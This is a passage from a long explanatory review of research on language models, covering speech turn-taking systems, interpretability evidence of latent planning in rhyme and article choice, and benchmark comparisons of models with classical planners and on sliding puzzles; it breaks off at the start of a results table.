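Jones and Bergen argue that simple tricks can't explain success, because a machine has to seem more human than half of the real people it competes with. The Finnish results weaken this argument, since judges there preferred the model to real people because of a comma and a verb ending. Tricks of style can evidently determine which of two witnesses a judge picks when both give sensible answers, but they can't produce those answers. The tests are therefore decent evidence of fluent and relevant conversation, though they provide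 very little evidence about whether the machine intended to communicate anything.

### Taking turns in speech

All of these conversations were typed, which removes everything that depends on sound and timing. When people talk aloud, the most common gap between turns is about 200 milliseconds, which *Neither Silence nor Overlap Is Failure* (Shamsaie and Modarressi, 2026) describes as universal across languages.

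That is too little time to notice that someone has stopped, decide what to say and begin saying it. So listeners use grammar and intonation to predict when the speaker will finish, and prepare their reply in the meantime. If Ann says, "It's going to pour, so don't leave without your…", Ben can guess the last word and have "It's in the car" ready before she reaches it. Ordinary conversation therefore involves planning for the future, if only a second or so ahead.

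Conventional voice assistants wait for a silence, turn the recording into text, have a language model write a reply, and read it out. Engineers have since built "full-duplex" models, which listen and speak at the same time. One of the first was Moshi, released in 2024. According to *Full-Duplex Speech Models Take the Floor When Asked, Not When Needed* (2026), Moshi uses parallel streams of audio together with an inner monologue in text.

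At each very short step, such a model takes in the latest slice of the other person's voice and produces the next slice of its own, which is silence while it is only listening. Its inner monologue contains the words it is saying and helps keep its speech coherent. The model doesn't need a signal that its turn has come, because it can produce speech instead of silence at any step. It can also fall silent when someone interrupts.

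Other engineers keep the listening, writing and speaking programs separate and add a module that determines when the system should speak. *HiThink Turn* (2026) describes such a module, which processes incoming speech in 240-millisecond slices. The whole system replies after 0.625 seconds on average, about three times the usual gap between human speakers.

### Timing and interruptions

The standard test of these systems is Full-Duplex-Bench (2025). According to *An LLM Is All You Need* (2026), it checks whether a model stays quiet when a speaker pauses, takes its turn when the speaker has finished, and responds when the speaker interrupts. It also covers backchannels, the words like "mm-hm" and "right" that listeners use to show they are following. A later version adds harder cases, such as another person talking in the background.

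Replying quickly makes it harder for a model to wait until a speaker has finished. *Full-duplex Spoken Language Modeling with Discrete Diffusion* (2026) reports that a model trained on recorded telephone conversations replied faster than a version trained without them, but was worse at waiting through a speaker's hesitations. The version trained without the recordings waited for better evidence that the speaker had finished. *DuplexSLA* (2026) reports a delay of about 0.3 seconds with few errors. In its developers' tests, the model also handled backchannels (short listener responses such as "mm-hm") correctly in 98% of cases, while no other system exceeded 40%.

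Shamsaie and Modarressi think such tests reward the wrong behaviour. Whether a silence is awkward depends on what the speaker wants. Someone who asks "Is it raining?" wants an answer at once, but someone who sighs "Why does it always rain on my day off?" may not want one. They collected 9,728 moments from recorded and synthetic conversations and had at least three people label what the speaker wanted at each. They then compared the timing of 11 voice systems with that of people in similar situations. On a scale from 0 to 1, a system that never spoke would have scored 0.18, the best system, OpenAI's gpt-realtime-2, scored 0.47, and people scored 0.86.

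| | People | Voice systems |
|---|---|---|
| Replied within a second when the speaker wanted an immediate answer | 78% | 95–97% for Moshi, 62–76% for cautious systems |
| Replied within a second to a rhetorical question | 7% | much the same as above |
| Stayed silent after a rhetorical question | 74% | 24% at best |
| Began an invited backchannel while the other was still talking | 63% | 14% at best |
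| Typical length of a backchannel | 1.1 seconds | 8.4 seconds |

Moshi usually replies in about a quarter of a second. That speed put it second when Shamsaie and Modarressi scored the systems in the older way, but it came tenth on the new test because it replies that quickly whatever the speaker wants. Google's Gemini 3.1 Flash Live did slightly better when set to think for longer, although its typical delay rose from 0.31 to 0.74 seconds. Listeners' judgements agreed much more closely with the new scores than with the old ones, which is some reason to trust the new ones, though the human timing data came only from English conversations.

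A quick reply doesn't show that a machine has planned ahead. To answer within a fifth of a second, a person has to start preparing before the speaker finishes, but a fast enough computer could wait for the speaker to stop before starting on its answer. Joining in at the right moment while the speaker is still talking is better evidence of looking ahead, and voice systems rarely did it. *Full-Duplex Speech Models Take the Floor When Asked, Not When Needed* points to a related weakness. When a speaker is searching for a word, a human listener will often supply it, but the models mostly spoke up when someone asked them to.

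### How human the voices sound

*Human or Machine?* (Li, Gao and colleagues, 2026) reports a Turing test on speech. Twenty-eight volunteers recorded conversations in English or Chinese with nine voice systems, including versions of GPT-4o, Gemini and Claude. Most of the recordings lasted between 20 and 60 seconds. In an online game, 397 people listened to these recordings and to conversations between two people, and said whether the second speaker was human. They made 2,968 judgements.

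No system came close to passing as human. Listeners judged the machines to be human 7% to 31% of the time, depending on the system, compared with 87% for real people speaking English and 70% for those speaking Chinese. Listeners most familiar with AI were right 78.8% of the time and those least familiar 64.2%, so experience did seem to help here.

Timing can't explain this failure, because Li and colleagues evened out the pauses in the recordings and removed many of the human conversations in which people interrupted each other, which the machines couldn't yet do. Raters scored the systems close to people for logic and for remembering what had been said, but well below them for rhythm, stress and emotion, so the words weren't the main problem either. Raters also found the machines too formal and too eager to agree. For example, a system might call a speaker's plan to spend five days in Korea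 a "fantastic choice".

The listeners only heard short recordings and couldn't ask their own questions, so sound wasn't the only difference from Jones and Bergen's test. The systems also date from 2025 or earlier. Still, many of them were instructed to play a friend or a parent and to sound human, but unlike GPT-4.5's persona prompt, these instructions weren't enough to make them pass as human. People may still be able to recognize a machine by its speech even if it can pass for a person in writing.

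## Whether language models choose later words before they write earlier ones

Anyone who says "take an umbrella" has to settle on "umbrella", or at least on a word that begins with a vowel sound, before saying "an". A language model writing the same phrase may do something similar, with a representation of "umbrella" already active in the network and making "an" more likely. Or it may write "an" by chance and then pick a noun that fits. The phrase is the same either way, so researchers have to look inside the network to tell which happened. They call the first process latent planning, because the plan stays inside the network instead of being written out in a reasoning trace.

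Asking a model whether it chooses later words first wouldn't settle the question, because its description of its own computation can be wrong. Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, asked Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small model that Anthropic released in October 2024, how it had added 36 and 59. It described carrying the one, but inside the network, one group of computations had estimated the sum while another worked out its last digit.

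### Why reading a future word isn't enough

The simplest way to look for a plan is to train a small classifier, called a probe, on the network's activity at one token to predict which word the model will write several tokens later. A successful prediction does not by itself show that the model has already chosen the word.

Hanna and Ameisen (2026) explain in *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* why predicting a later word from a model's internal state doesn't show that the model already represents that word. Suppose a model only counts 0, 2, 4, 6 and so on. When it reaches 4, a probe could predict that it will write 10 three numbers later, because 10 follows from the current number and the rule. But the model only has to add two to the last number, and doesn't need to represent 10 until it gets there.

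Hanna and Ameisen found a similar gap in real models. They repeated an earlier study that had asked models to continue a story by introducing an animal, and had trained probes to predict the animal before the sentence began. The probes worked fairly well on some models. They then inserted the network's activity from the end of one prompt at the end of another prompt that had produced a different animal. If that activity contained the choice of animal, the second prompt should now have produced the first prompt's animal. It did so in fewer than 10% of cases, and usually the animal didn't change at all. The sentences also showed little sign of planning. One introduced "a small, curious fox", but those adjectives fit many other animals.

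Hanna and Ameisen therefore say that a model is planning only if it has a representation of a later word or concept that meets two conditions:

1. *Forward planning:* the representation causes the model to write that word later on.
2. *Backward planning:* the representation also causes the model to write earlier words that prepare for it.

A model completing "The capital of Texas" might represent "Austin" as soon as it has read "Texas", and removing that representation might stop it from writing "Austin". That would be forward planning. But the next word is "is" whatever the capital is called, so the representation probably has no effect on it. The difference between preparing a later word and choosing earlier words to fit it resembles the distinction psychologists draw between intention and planning.

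### The rabbit in Claude 3.5 Haiku

The best-known evidence that a model can meet both conditions comes from a couplet. Lindsey and colleagues gave Haiku the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it" and asked for a rhyme. It wrote, "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". The researchers expected to find that the model had improvised, waiting until the end of the line to choose a word that rhymed and made sense.

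To check, they needed to identify what the network was representing, which is hard because a single unit usually responds to many unrelated things. They trained a second network, called a transcoder, to reproduce the work of some of Haiku's components using 30 million "features", only a few of which are active at a time. Researchers label a feature by looking at the texts that activate it most strongly. If these all mention rabbits, they call it a "rabbit" feature. They can then trace which features strengthened which others as Haiku produced a particular word. Because the transcoder only approximates Haiku, this trace is a hypothesis, which they test by altering the features in Haiku itself and seeing whether its output changes as predicted.

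Features for "rabbit" and "habit" were active at the line break, before Haiku had written any of the second line. Lindsey and colleagues altered them in several ways:

- When they suppressed "rabbit", Haiku tended to end the line with "habit" instead, as in "His hunger was a powerful habit". The comparison with "like" had gone too, since it no longer led anywhere.
- When they suppressed both words and added a "green" feature from another poem, the line was likely to end in "green".
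- When they made that change at any other token, it had no effect.

They also added "rabbit" or "green" at the line break in 25 other poems, and the next line ended with the added word 70% of the time. One poem began, "The silver moon casts its gentle light". Haiku had followed this with a line about the peaceful night, but with "green" added, it wrote, "Upon the meadow's verdant green".

The "rabbit" representation affected both the last word and the words before it, so in this couplet Haiku was planning by Hanna and Ameisen's definition. This is a counterexample to the argument that a system trained to predict the next word can't take later words into account. Such training may even encourage a network to do so, because one that already represents "rabbit" can better predict whether "like" comes next.

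The experiment doesn't show how often Haiku plans. Lindsey and colleagues found features for planned words in only about half of the poems they examined, either because the transcoder missed some or because the model didn't always plan. They say their methods gave satisfying insight into about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and that the published cases are successes. The 70% figure shows that Haiku can usually write toward a planned word that researchers have inserted, but not that it usually chooses one itself.

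Anthropic researchers later repeated the experiment on a much stronger model, Claude Opus 4.6, using a different method. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) trained one copy of the model to describe the model's internal activity in English and another to turn the descriptions back into activity. The description at the line break mentioned a rabbit. They changed "rabbit" to "mouse", "habit" to "house" and "carrots" to "cheese", turned the original and edited descriptions back into activity, and added the difference between the two to the model's activity at the line break. The model then wrote, "His hunger was like a ferocious mouse".

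The edit worked only about half the time, and some of the lines were odd, such as one ending with "a mouse in a house of a cat". The couplet was also well known by then, so it may have been in Opus 4.6's training data. That could explain why the model planned to use "rabbit", but not why editing the plan changed the line.

### "A" or "an" in Qwen-3

Hanna and Ameisen tested whether planning depends on a model's size, using five Qwen-3 models with 0.6 billion to 14 billion weights. The models are open, so anyone can download and examine them. In the main task, the models had to complete sentences like "Someone who handles financial records is". The expected answer is "an accountant", and a model can't reliably choose "an" unless the coming noun affects the choice.

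Of the 458 sentences, 353 called for "a", so a model that always wrote "a" would have been right 77% of the time without planning. The real test of planning is therefore the other 105 sentences, which called for "an". The two smallest models always wrote "a". The models with 4 and 8 billion weights did progressively better, and the largest wrote "an" in more than 80% of the sentences that needed it.

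The small models failed even when they could work out the answer. In a second task, a model had to complete a statement such as "There were 5 dogs but 4 left. Now there". Small models could do the subtraction, but the result didn't affect the verb before it, so they wrote things like "there are 1 dog".

Hanna and Ameisen used transcoders to find the features responsible. They counted a feature as a planning feature if it was active just before the article and was connected with the coming noun, meaning that it directly raised the noun's probability or that the noun appeared in at least five of the ten texts that activated the feature most. When they set these features to zero in cases where a model had correctly written "an", that word became less likely. They also multiplied the features by five where a model had wrongly written "a", which made "an" much more likely. This worked even in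 the models with 4 and 8 billion weights, which suggests that they had the beginnings of the same mechanism. Multiplying randomly chosen features didn't help.

Hanna and Ameisen point out that the same thing happens with "is 1 dog", which is not a stock phrase. This counts against the explanation that the model does no planning and just treats "an accountant" as a single unit. They also tested whether the "accountant" feature directly favours "an" because the two words are associated. When they boosted the planning features again while holding all the others fixed, the effect was much weaker, so most of the influence must pass through intermediate features, such as ones that favour writing "an". This is good evidence that the model plans, although only a word or two ahead.

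The ability also did not extend to every similar task. In Chinese, a noun often needs a particular measure word before it, somewhat like "loaf" in "a loaf of bread". Swapping the planning features between ten Chinese sentences changed the measure word as expected in 20% of cases in the weakest model and 52% in the best. In Spanish, where the model had to choose between "el" and "la", the researchers found few planning features, and altering them did little. Hanna and Ameisen conclude that models learn to plan piecemeal, starting with the cases that matter most for predicting their training text.

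### Couplets in Qwen-3

Couplets require a longer plan, and the Qwen-3 models planned much less than Haiku when writing them. Hanna and Ameisen gave them 985 opening lines. The model with 14 billion weights produced a proper rhyme about 60% of the time, but it usually seemed to choose the rhyming word only late in the line.

One of its couplets was "Fury burns where calm once stayed, / Hope flickers where the shadows laid". The model showed little sign of having planned the ending when it began the second line. About halfway through, features that respond when a line of verse is nearing its end became active. They directed the model's attention back to the end of the first line, where other features represented the sound of "stayed". The network carried that sound forward, which eventually led it to write "laid".

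To test for forward planning, the researchers suppressed the features for the original sound at the end of the first line and strengthened those for a different one. The larger models then switched to the new rhyme in up to 40% of cases, so those features influenced a word several tokens later.

To test for backward planning, the researchers checked whether the earlier words of the altered line made the new rhyme more likely. They removed the last word from both the original second line and the altered one, then had the model complete each while they continued to push it toward the new rhyme. The model produced that rhyme about equally often from either beginning, so the changed words in the middle of the line had not made it more likely.

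There were some exceptions over short distances. In a few couplets, the largest model had a feature for a specific word, such as "night", that was active before it wrote "in the night". Strengthening that feature in a children's story changed "She saw a cat and started to follow it" to "She saw a cat in the night". But even in the largest model, only about 10% of attempts to steer the text this way produced a sensible sentence that contained the word and had adapted to fit it.

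Hanna and Ameisen suggest a reason why models plan so little. If a model fails to predict "an" during pre-training, the training text supplies it anyway, so the model can still predict "accountant" next. Training might push a model to plan more if it had to continue from its own mistakes, as many models do in reinforcement learning. They didn't test this hypothesis.

### Why another study found planning everywhere

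In *What's the Plan?* (January 2026), Maar, Paperno and colleagues tested 23 open models with 1 billion to 32 billion weights and concluded more broadly that latent planning is a "universal mechanism" present even in the smallest. They too require both forward and backward planning, and some of their models were from the Qwen-3 family, so the disagreement comes mainly from how the two teams tested for planning.

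Maar and colleagues changed a model's rhymes without using transcoders. They averaged the model's activity at the end of many lines that rhymed with "sick", did the same for lines that rhymed with "pain", and subtracted the first average from the second. Adding the difference to the model's activity at a single token, a technique called steering, pushed the model from the first rhyme toward the second. One model followed a line about a bird's wing with "Soaring above where true joy will sing". When they steered it toward words like "light", it wrote "Soaring above bathed in a golden light".

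To test for backward planning, the researchers took a finished second line, such as "And stood for years, enduring every trick", and removed its last word and the whole first line, so that nothing indicated the line belonged to a rhyme. If a model still tended to complete the line with "trick", or another word that rhymed with it, then the earlier words in the line must have led to that ending. Every model did this more often than chance.

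This test can detect weaker effects than Hanna and Ameisen's. They left the first line in place and kept pushing the model toward the new rhyme, which could easily hide a small effect from the words in between. But a line can pass Maar's test because of its last few words alone. "Bathed in a golden" makes "light" very likely, even if the model began preparing for "light" only two or three words earlier. That would be the short-range planning that Hanna and Ameisen also found, so the two sets of results differ less than their conclusions suggest.

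When Maar and colleagues steered the 23 models toward a different noun, the models also changed "a" or "an" to match, whereas the smallest Qwen-3 models had always written "a". But Maar's task was easier, because the team kept only questions that at least two of three fairly small models could answer, and every prompt included a worked example with "an".

They also checked whether steering changed a number only by changing the verb before it, using a question about lost keys whose right answer was "are 3". Steering Gemma 3, an open Google model with 27 billion weights, toward the answer "1" made it write "is" 93% of the time and "1" 58% of the time. When the researchers typed "is" into the prompts themselves, the model never answered "1", so the steering must have altered something about the number as well. On most of the other questions, however, steering rarely changed the number.

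*Detecting and Characterizing Planning in Language Models* (Nainani, Watts and colleagues, 2025) uses a stricter definition of planning and gets a different result. It requires a representation of one specific later word. Suppressing that representation must change the next token, change at least one token in between, and remove the later word from the output. A 2-billion-weight version of Gemma 2 answered the carrot line with "A tasty treat, a crunchy habit", which rhymes, but nothing in the network passed the test. The features for "habit" mattered only at the end. Maar and colleagues would also count a plan for a sound, which a model can have without having chosen a word. Their attempts to steer models between the words "night" and "light" worked less well than steering between rhymes.

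### Where a model keeps the rhyme

A person writing the second line of a couplet could choose a rhyme before starting the line, or look back at the first line when nearing the end. In *Where's the Plan?*, Ma and Rui (2026) tried to distinguish between these two methods in 14 open models with up to 70 billion weights.

The researchers first trained probes on the model's activity at the line break. In the largest model of each of the three families, a probe could predict the coming rhyme much better from there than from the words that followed. To find out whether the models used this information, the researchers paired prompts that differed in one word, such as "She felt a sudden sense of fright" and "She felt a sudden sense of fear". They copied the model's activity at one position from the second prompt into the first and checked whether the model now rhymed with "fear". The table shows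 how often the rhyme changed in the largest model of each family.

| Model | Activity copied at the last word of the first line | Activity copied at the line break |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3, 27 billion weights | 85% | 67% |
| Qwen-3, 32 billion weights | 76% | 1% |
| Llama 3.1, 70 billion weights | 75% | 2% |

At the line break, the figure never exceeded 7% for the other 11 models. Only the largest Gemma model had moved information about the rhyme to the line break and relied on it there, as Haiku seems to do. The others kept drawing on the earlier rhyming word itself. The Qwen and Llama models in the table had readable information about the rhyme at the line break but used almost none of it, much as the counting model doesn't use 10 when it is writing 4. Ma and Rui used only five pairs of prompts, so the exact percentages are uncertain, but the contrast is too large to be explained by sampling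 error.

They traced the move in Gemma to five attention heads, the parts of the network that carry information from one token to another. Copying only what those five heads had brought over from the rhyming word changed the rhyme 57% of the time. Replacing all the activity at the line break, in the single layer where this worked best, changed it 63% of the time.

These results weaken some of Maar's evidence. Maar and colleagues could steer every model at the last word of the first line, but steering at the line break had a pronounced effect in only two sizes of Gemma. Altering the model's representation of "fright" may only change the word it has to rhyme with, which would change the ending even if the model had planned nothing. This objection doesn't apply to the test with the first line removed, because that test also works on lines that nobody has steered.

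Ma and Rui's test doesn't measure backward planning, because they supplied the opening words of the second line and measured only whether the final rhyme changed. A model that keeps attending to "fright" could still be using it to choose earlier words that lead to "night". Maar and colleagues found signs of this in a version of Gemma 2 with 9 billion weights. Two of its attention heads attended to the end of the first line throughout the second, but they affected word choice only at certain points, mostly near the end. So where the model holds information about the rhyme doesn't settle whether it chooses earlier words to lead to that rhyme.

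### How far ahead the planning reaches

The longest plans that researchers have confirmed by altering them cover about one line of verse or code. In the carrot couplet, six words separate the line break from "rabbit". Nainani and colleagues found a plan of similar length when Gemma 2 wrote a program to sort a list of pairs by their second item. Just before writing a comma, the model already represented the "1" that it would write eight tokens later to select that item. When the researchers suppressed this representation, the model closed the bracket instead and the program no longer worked. On other similar programming tasks, the same model wrote its code without planning ahead.

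Most evidence about longer distances comes from studies that read a model's activity without altering it. These studies can't establish planning, but they also suggest that any planning extends only a short way ahead. Probes that Ma and Rui trained on ordinary text predicted the eighth token ahead no better than guesses based on word frequency. *ParaScopes* (2025) examined a small Llama model between paragraphs and found that its activity revealed about as much about the next paragraph as seeing that paragraph's first 5 to 10 tokens would.

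How far ahead a model encodes its output depends on the task. *Internal Planning in Language Models* (2025) found that models trained on an artificial grammar mainly encoded the next few tokens, while models trained to find a path through a network encoded more about later steps. *How Far Ahead Do LLMs Plan?* (2026) reports that a model's activity during a reasoning trace generally reveals little about the steps to come, except in tasks whose traces follow a regular pattern. In those tasks, the later steps may be predictable without a plan, as they are when counting in twos.

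A model that has already chosen its answer might plan across a whole explanation. Maar and colleagues see signs of both forward and backward planning in experiments they cite, where a prompt nudged models toward a wrong answer and the models often wrote reasoning that led up to it. But the nudge was in the prompt, so a model could have kept referring back to it while writing, as most models do with the rhyming word.

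These results don't set an upper limit on planning in language models. A simple probe can miss information that the network stores in a complicated form, and an experiment that tests for a single word will miss a plan for an argument or a plot. Most of the models tested were also small, and planning increased with size in the Qwen-3 family. Opus 4.6, the strongest model tested, is no longer among the most capable.

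### How this compares with a person planning a sentence

People also plan only part of what they say. Maar and colleagues cite research showing that speakers prepare some of their words in advance but have a limited capacity to plan. Someone who says "take a... an umbrella" started the phrase before the noun was ready. Both people and models mix planning with improvisation, and in both, a planned word can change the words before it. Haiku had "rabbit" and "habit" active at once, much as a poet might have two rhymes in mind, but the experiment doesn't show that the network tried out a line for each before choosing.

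A language model's plan differs most clearly from a speaker's in what it represents. A speaker usually starts with something to get across and looks for words to do it. In the couplets, the researchers found representations of words and sounds. The "accountant" feature in Qwen-3 seems to represent accountants in any context, not just when the model is about to mention one. None of these experiments identified a representation of what a reader was meant to believe, which Grice's account of communication would require.

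Planning a sentence is also different from planning for the future. Suppose Ben pictures Ann walking home in the rain this evening and tells her to take an umbrella. He looks ahead a fraction of a second to choose "an", and several hours to see why she will need the umbrella. The experiments on couplets and articles test the first kind of planning. A model could choose "umbrella" before it wrote "an" without representing anything about Ann's walk home.

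## Whether language models can solve planning problems they have not seen

Choosing a rhyme before writing the line is planning on a very small scale. Classical planning problems can require hundreds of actions, and a program can check the answer. Until late 2024, language models failed at all but the easiest of these problems, and sceptics relied heavily on those failures. The best models now solve about as many as the best specialised planning programs.

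### A small planning problem and how to check it

Valmeekam, Olmo and colleagues (2022), in *PlanBench*, give an example with four coloured blocks. A red block sits on a blue one, and a yellow block sits on an orange one. The goal is to have the orange block on the red one. A hand can hold one block at a time and can lift a block only if nothing is on top of it. Four actions are enough:

| Action | What must be true first | What changes |
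|---|---|---|
| Unstack yellow from orange | Yellow is on orange, nothing is on yellow, the hand is empty | The hand holds yellow, and nothing is on orange |
| Put yellow down | The hand holds yellow | Yellow is on the table, and the hand is empty |
| Pick up orange | Orange is on the table, nothing is on it, the hand is empty | The hand holds orange |
| Stack orange on red | The hand holds orange, nothing is on red | Orange is on red, and the hand is empty |

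To check a plan, a program keeps a list of facts, as STRIPS did, and updates it after each action. The plan is valid if each action's requirements are on the list just before that action is taken and the goal is on the list at the end. A plan that began with picking up the orange block would fail at once, because the yellow block is on top of it. The same method works for parcels and trucks, where a plan fails if it unloads a parcel in London before the truck has driven there.

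The checker also accepts plans with unnecessary actions. GPT-4 took six actions to solve this problem because it moved the red block to the table unnecessarily.

Mystery Blocksworld tests whether a model relies on familiar names by replacing them, but the replacements, such as "attack" for "pick up", have their own meanings, which might mislead the model. By 2024 the disguise had also been public long enough that it could have entered the training data. Random strings avoid both problems, but they may be harder to copy and tell apart, which would exaggerate the model's drop in performance.

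### The early failures

*On the Planning Abilities of Large Language Models* (2023) reports that GPT-3 and BLOOM, an open model of the same period, did poorly on problems with at most five blocks. Most of these problems needed no more than eight actions, and people solved 78% in a preliminary trial.

Larger models improved slowly. In September 2024, Valmeekam and colleagues reported that the best ordinary language model solved 62.6% of 600 problems with three to five blocks, and that none reached 5% when the names were misleading. OpenAI's o1-preview, which writes a reasoning trace, solved 97.8% of the original problems, 52.8% with misleading names and 37.3% with random strings as names. It solved only 23.6% of 110 larger problems that needed at least 20 actions. Of 100 impossible problems, it recognised 27 as impossible and wrote complete plans for 54. It was also expensive, at about $42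 per 100 problems, while the conventional planner Fast Downward solved all 600 original problems on a personal computer in about a quarter of a second each.

In *Can LLM-Reasoning Models Replace Classical Planning?*, Goebel and Zips (2025) tested nine models on 93 problems from planning competitions. The two best, o1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet with its reasoning turned on, each solved 63.4%. The models did well on problems about stacking blocks and running lifts, but badly on those about mixing drinks and tidying a house with a robot. Because the problems dated from 2000 to 2014, Goebel and Zips couldn't tell whether a model had worked out a plan or remembered one, which would require testing the models on new problems.

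### The test on 360 new problems

Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp (2025), in *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners*, generated 45 new problems in each of eight domains from a 2023 planning competition. These problems were much harder than those in PlanBench. The largest blocks problem had 477 blocks, and some problems took a conventional planner more than 1,000 steps.

Each model received the rules and the problem in the formal language that planning programs read, along with two solved examples from other domains and a list of common mistakes. It had one attempt and no tools. An independent program, VAL, checked every plan. For comparison, the researchers ran three conventional planners, including two winners from the 2023 competition, and gave each planner 30 minutes per problem on one processor core. They then repeated the test with every name replaced by a random string,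 which makes no difference to a conventional planner.

The table compares the best of those planners, Scorpion Maidu, with Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro and OpenAI's GPT-5. Each domain has 45 problems.

| Domain | Scorpion Maidu | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini, scrambled names | GPT-5 | GPT-5, scrambled names |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blocksworld (stacking blocks) | 29 | 34 | 31 | 21 | 12 |
| Childsnack (sandwiches for children with allergies) | 23 | 44 | 40 | 38 | 33 |
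| Floortile (robots painting floor patterns) | 21 | 25 | 18 | 10 | 3 |
| Miconic (a lift carrying passengers) | 45 | 36 | 35 | 35 | 28 |
| Rovers (planetary rovers collecting samples) | 31 | 16 | 15 | 14 | 10 |
| Sokoban (pushing boxes onto targets) | 22 | 15 | 14 | 15 | 7 |
| Spanner (collecting spanners to tighten nuts) | 30 | 45 | 44 | 45 | 38 |
| Transport (delivering parcels) | 33 | 30 | 34 | 27 | 21 |
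| Total out of 360 | 234 | 245 | 231 | 205 | 152 |

GPT-3.5 solved no problems. GPT-4.1 solved 20 with the original names and none with scrambled names. Within one company's models, the number solved rose from zero to roughly that of LAMA, a widely used conventional planner, which solved 204.

Gemini solved 11 more of the 360 problems than Scorpion Maidu, with one attempt at each, and this difference is best treated as a tie. It also depends on the mix of domains, since Gemini was ahead by 45 problems in four domains and behind by 34 in the other four. Someone who picked the best of the three conventional planners for each domain would have solved 253.

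The models did best where the same few actions repeat, as in making sandwiches or collecting spanners. They fell furthest behind in Rovers, where several vehicles have to divide the work. In Sokoban, a careless move can be impossible to undo, because the player can push boxes but not pull them, and a box pushed into a corner stays there. In Miconic, by contrast, finding a valid plan is easy because a lift can always carry its passengers one at a time, and all three planners solved every problem. Gemini's nine failures there may have been bookkeeping errors in very long plans, though Corrêa and colleagues don't break them down.

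The longest valid plan, a 1,729-step plan by GPT-5, was also for a Miconic problem. Keeping track of that many steps is impressive, since one illegal step would have made the plan invalid, but it doesn't show that GPT-5 can solve a hard puzzle of that length.

### How much the names helped

When the names in the problems were scrambled, Gemini 3.1 Pro solved about 6% fewer of them, GPT-5 26% fewer and DeepSeek-R1 41% fewer. All three models had relied on the names, but Gemini did so very little. It compensated by writing much longer reasoning traces, some of which hit its limit of 65,536 tokens.

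*When Planning Problems Become Hard for LLMs* (Debnath, Adedigba and Mallipeddi, 2026) found a larger effect by gradually replacing the names in a blocks problem. The share of valid plans fell from 67.5% with the normal names to 40% with all of them replaced, as the model wrote more malformed and illegal actions. But the model could write at most 2,048 tokens, which left little room for the extra work that Gemini did.

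However, Gemini's traces show that it often identified a scrambled domain from its structure. For instance, it recognised a grid with things to push as Sokoban, although nothing in the problem's wording indicated this. It did this consistently in Blocksworld, Floortile, Sokoban and Transport, and never in the other four domains. It may therefore have been drawing on old Sokoban solutions.

The scores give little support to that suspicion. If Gemini's success had depended on recognising the domains, it should have lost much less in those it recognised. Its total fell from 104 to 97 in those domains and from 141 to 134 in the others, a loss of seven problems in each group. Recognising a domain also supplies only general knowledge about it. The Sokoban boards were new, and even someone who knows the game well has to solve each new board.

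Gemini relied on general knowledge in Blocksworld. It often took every stack apart, put all the blocks on the table and built the goal arrangement from there. This well-known strategy always works but usually wastes moves. A person who used it would be applying a method rather than searching through possibilities, but most people would still say she had planned.

### What the comparison leaves out

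The conventional planners ran on a single core with 8 gigabytes of memory and often finished in seconds, whereas DeepSeek-R1 needs more than 1,000 gigabytes of memory on specialised chips. Even where a language model solved more problems than the planners, it used orders of magnitude more energy and time.

The test also accepted any valid plan, however long, and no model can guarantee that its plan is the shortest. Some conventional planners can prove that theirs is, and Corrêa and colleagues say that these planners still have a decisive advantage at that task.

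The score also doesn't measure whether a model can recognise that a goal is out of reach. *What We Talk About When We Talk About LLM Planning* suggests that this may be a separate ability. It analysed answers to 1,040 planning questions from small open models with up to 27 billion parameters. Larger models, and models that wrote out their reasoning, were better at identifying whether an action was legal and what it would change, but hardly any better at identifying which situations could ever arise or what must happen on the way to a goal. It is an open question whether the strongest models have the same gap.

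### The 8-puzzle

Schepanowski and Ling reached a much more pessimistic conclusion in *On the Limits of Innate Planning in Large Language Models* (November 2025). They tested four models on the 8-puzzle, a three-by-three tray with eight numbered tiles and one gap, in which the player slides tiles into the gap until they are in order. No solvable arrangement needs more than 31 moves. The models tried the same 50 random puzzles without tools, under three prompts. One prompt gave only the rules, one added worked examples, and one showed examples of a simple search.

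After a failure, a model could make up to three more attempts, starting from the last legal position it had reached. In some trials the researchers also told it what had gone wrong and how many moves the shortest solution would take. The table gives each model's best result.

| Model | Solved at the first attempt | Solved with further attempts |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 with reasoning | 30% | 68% |
| GPT-5-mini | 8% | 18% |
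| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 2% | 18% |
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion weights | 0% | 0% |

Even when GPT-5 solved a puzzle, it did so slowly and inefficiently. In the test condition where it did best, it took an average of 24 minutes and 75,000 tokens per solved puzzle, and made 49 moves where 21 would have been enough.

Schepanowski and Ling identified two main kinds of error. Models lost track of the board and tried to slide a tile that wasn't next to the gap. They also looped through the same positions or made moves that brought them no closer to the goal.

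To separate the two, the researchers kept track of the board for the model. At each turn they showed it the current board, a list of legal moves and its own previous move, and asked for one move. No model solved any puzzle. GPT-5 returned to an earlier position every time, and GPT-5-mini mostly wandered until it reached the 50-move limit.

This last result is weaker evidence than it looks, because the model had to start planning again at every turn with no record of what it had intended, and the run ended as soon as any position recurred. Schepanowski and Ling reply that a model could always have picked a different legal move. That is fair when the model reversed its last move, but it had no list of the positions it had visited earlier.

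### Why the two studies disagree

Newer models explain only part of the difference. Gemini 3.1 Pro wasn't in the 8-puzzle study, but GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro were in both studies. Gemini 2.5 Pro solved 161 of Corrêa's 360 problems, but only one 8-puzzle out of 50 on its first attempt.

In many of Corrêa's domains, a planner can deal with one passenger or parcel at a time, and finishing one job rarely undoes another. In the 8-puzzle, however, placing one tile often means moving others that were already in place. The notation also matters. An action such as "unstack yellow from orange" includes the block's position, whereas the 8-puzzle answers were bare lists of tile numbers, so the model had to work out every position itself.

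The scoring also differed, because Schepanowski and Ling counted a run as a failure if it repeated a position, while VAL accepts such a plan if it ends at the goal. They also limited each response to 64,000 tokens and 30 minutes, whereas Corrêa and colleagues set no limit beyond the provider's own. Nobody has varied these factors one by one, so it isn't clear which mattered most.

### Sliding puzzles in October 2026

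Ling has since repeated the exercise with newer models and larger puzzles. *Verifiable Efficiency Limits of Innate LLM Planning in Sliding Puzzles* (Cheng and Ling, 2026) used four-by-four boards, some with blocked squares. Seven models each tried 320 boards three times and had to write the whole solution in one response, without tools or feedback. Each board's shortest solution was between 10 and 40 moves long.

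| Model | Solved | Average extra moves when solved | Solved in the fewest possible moves |
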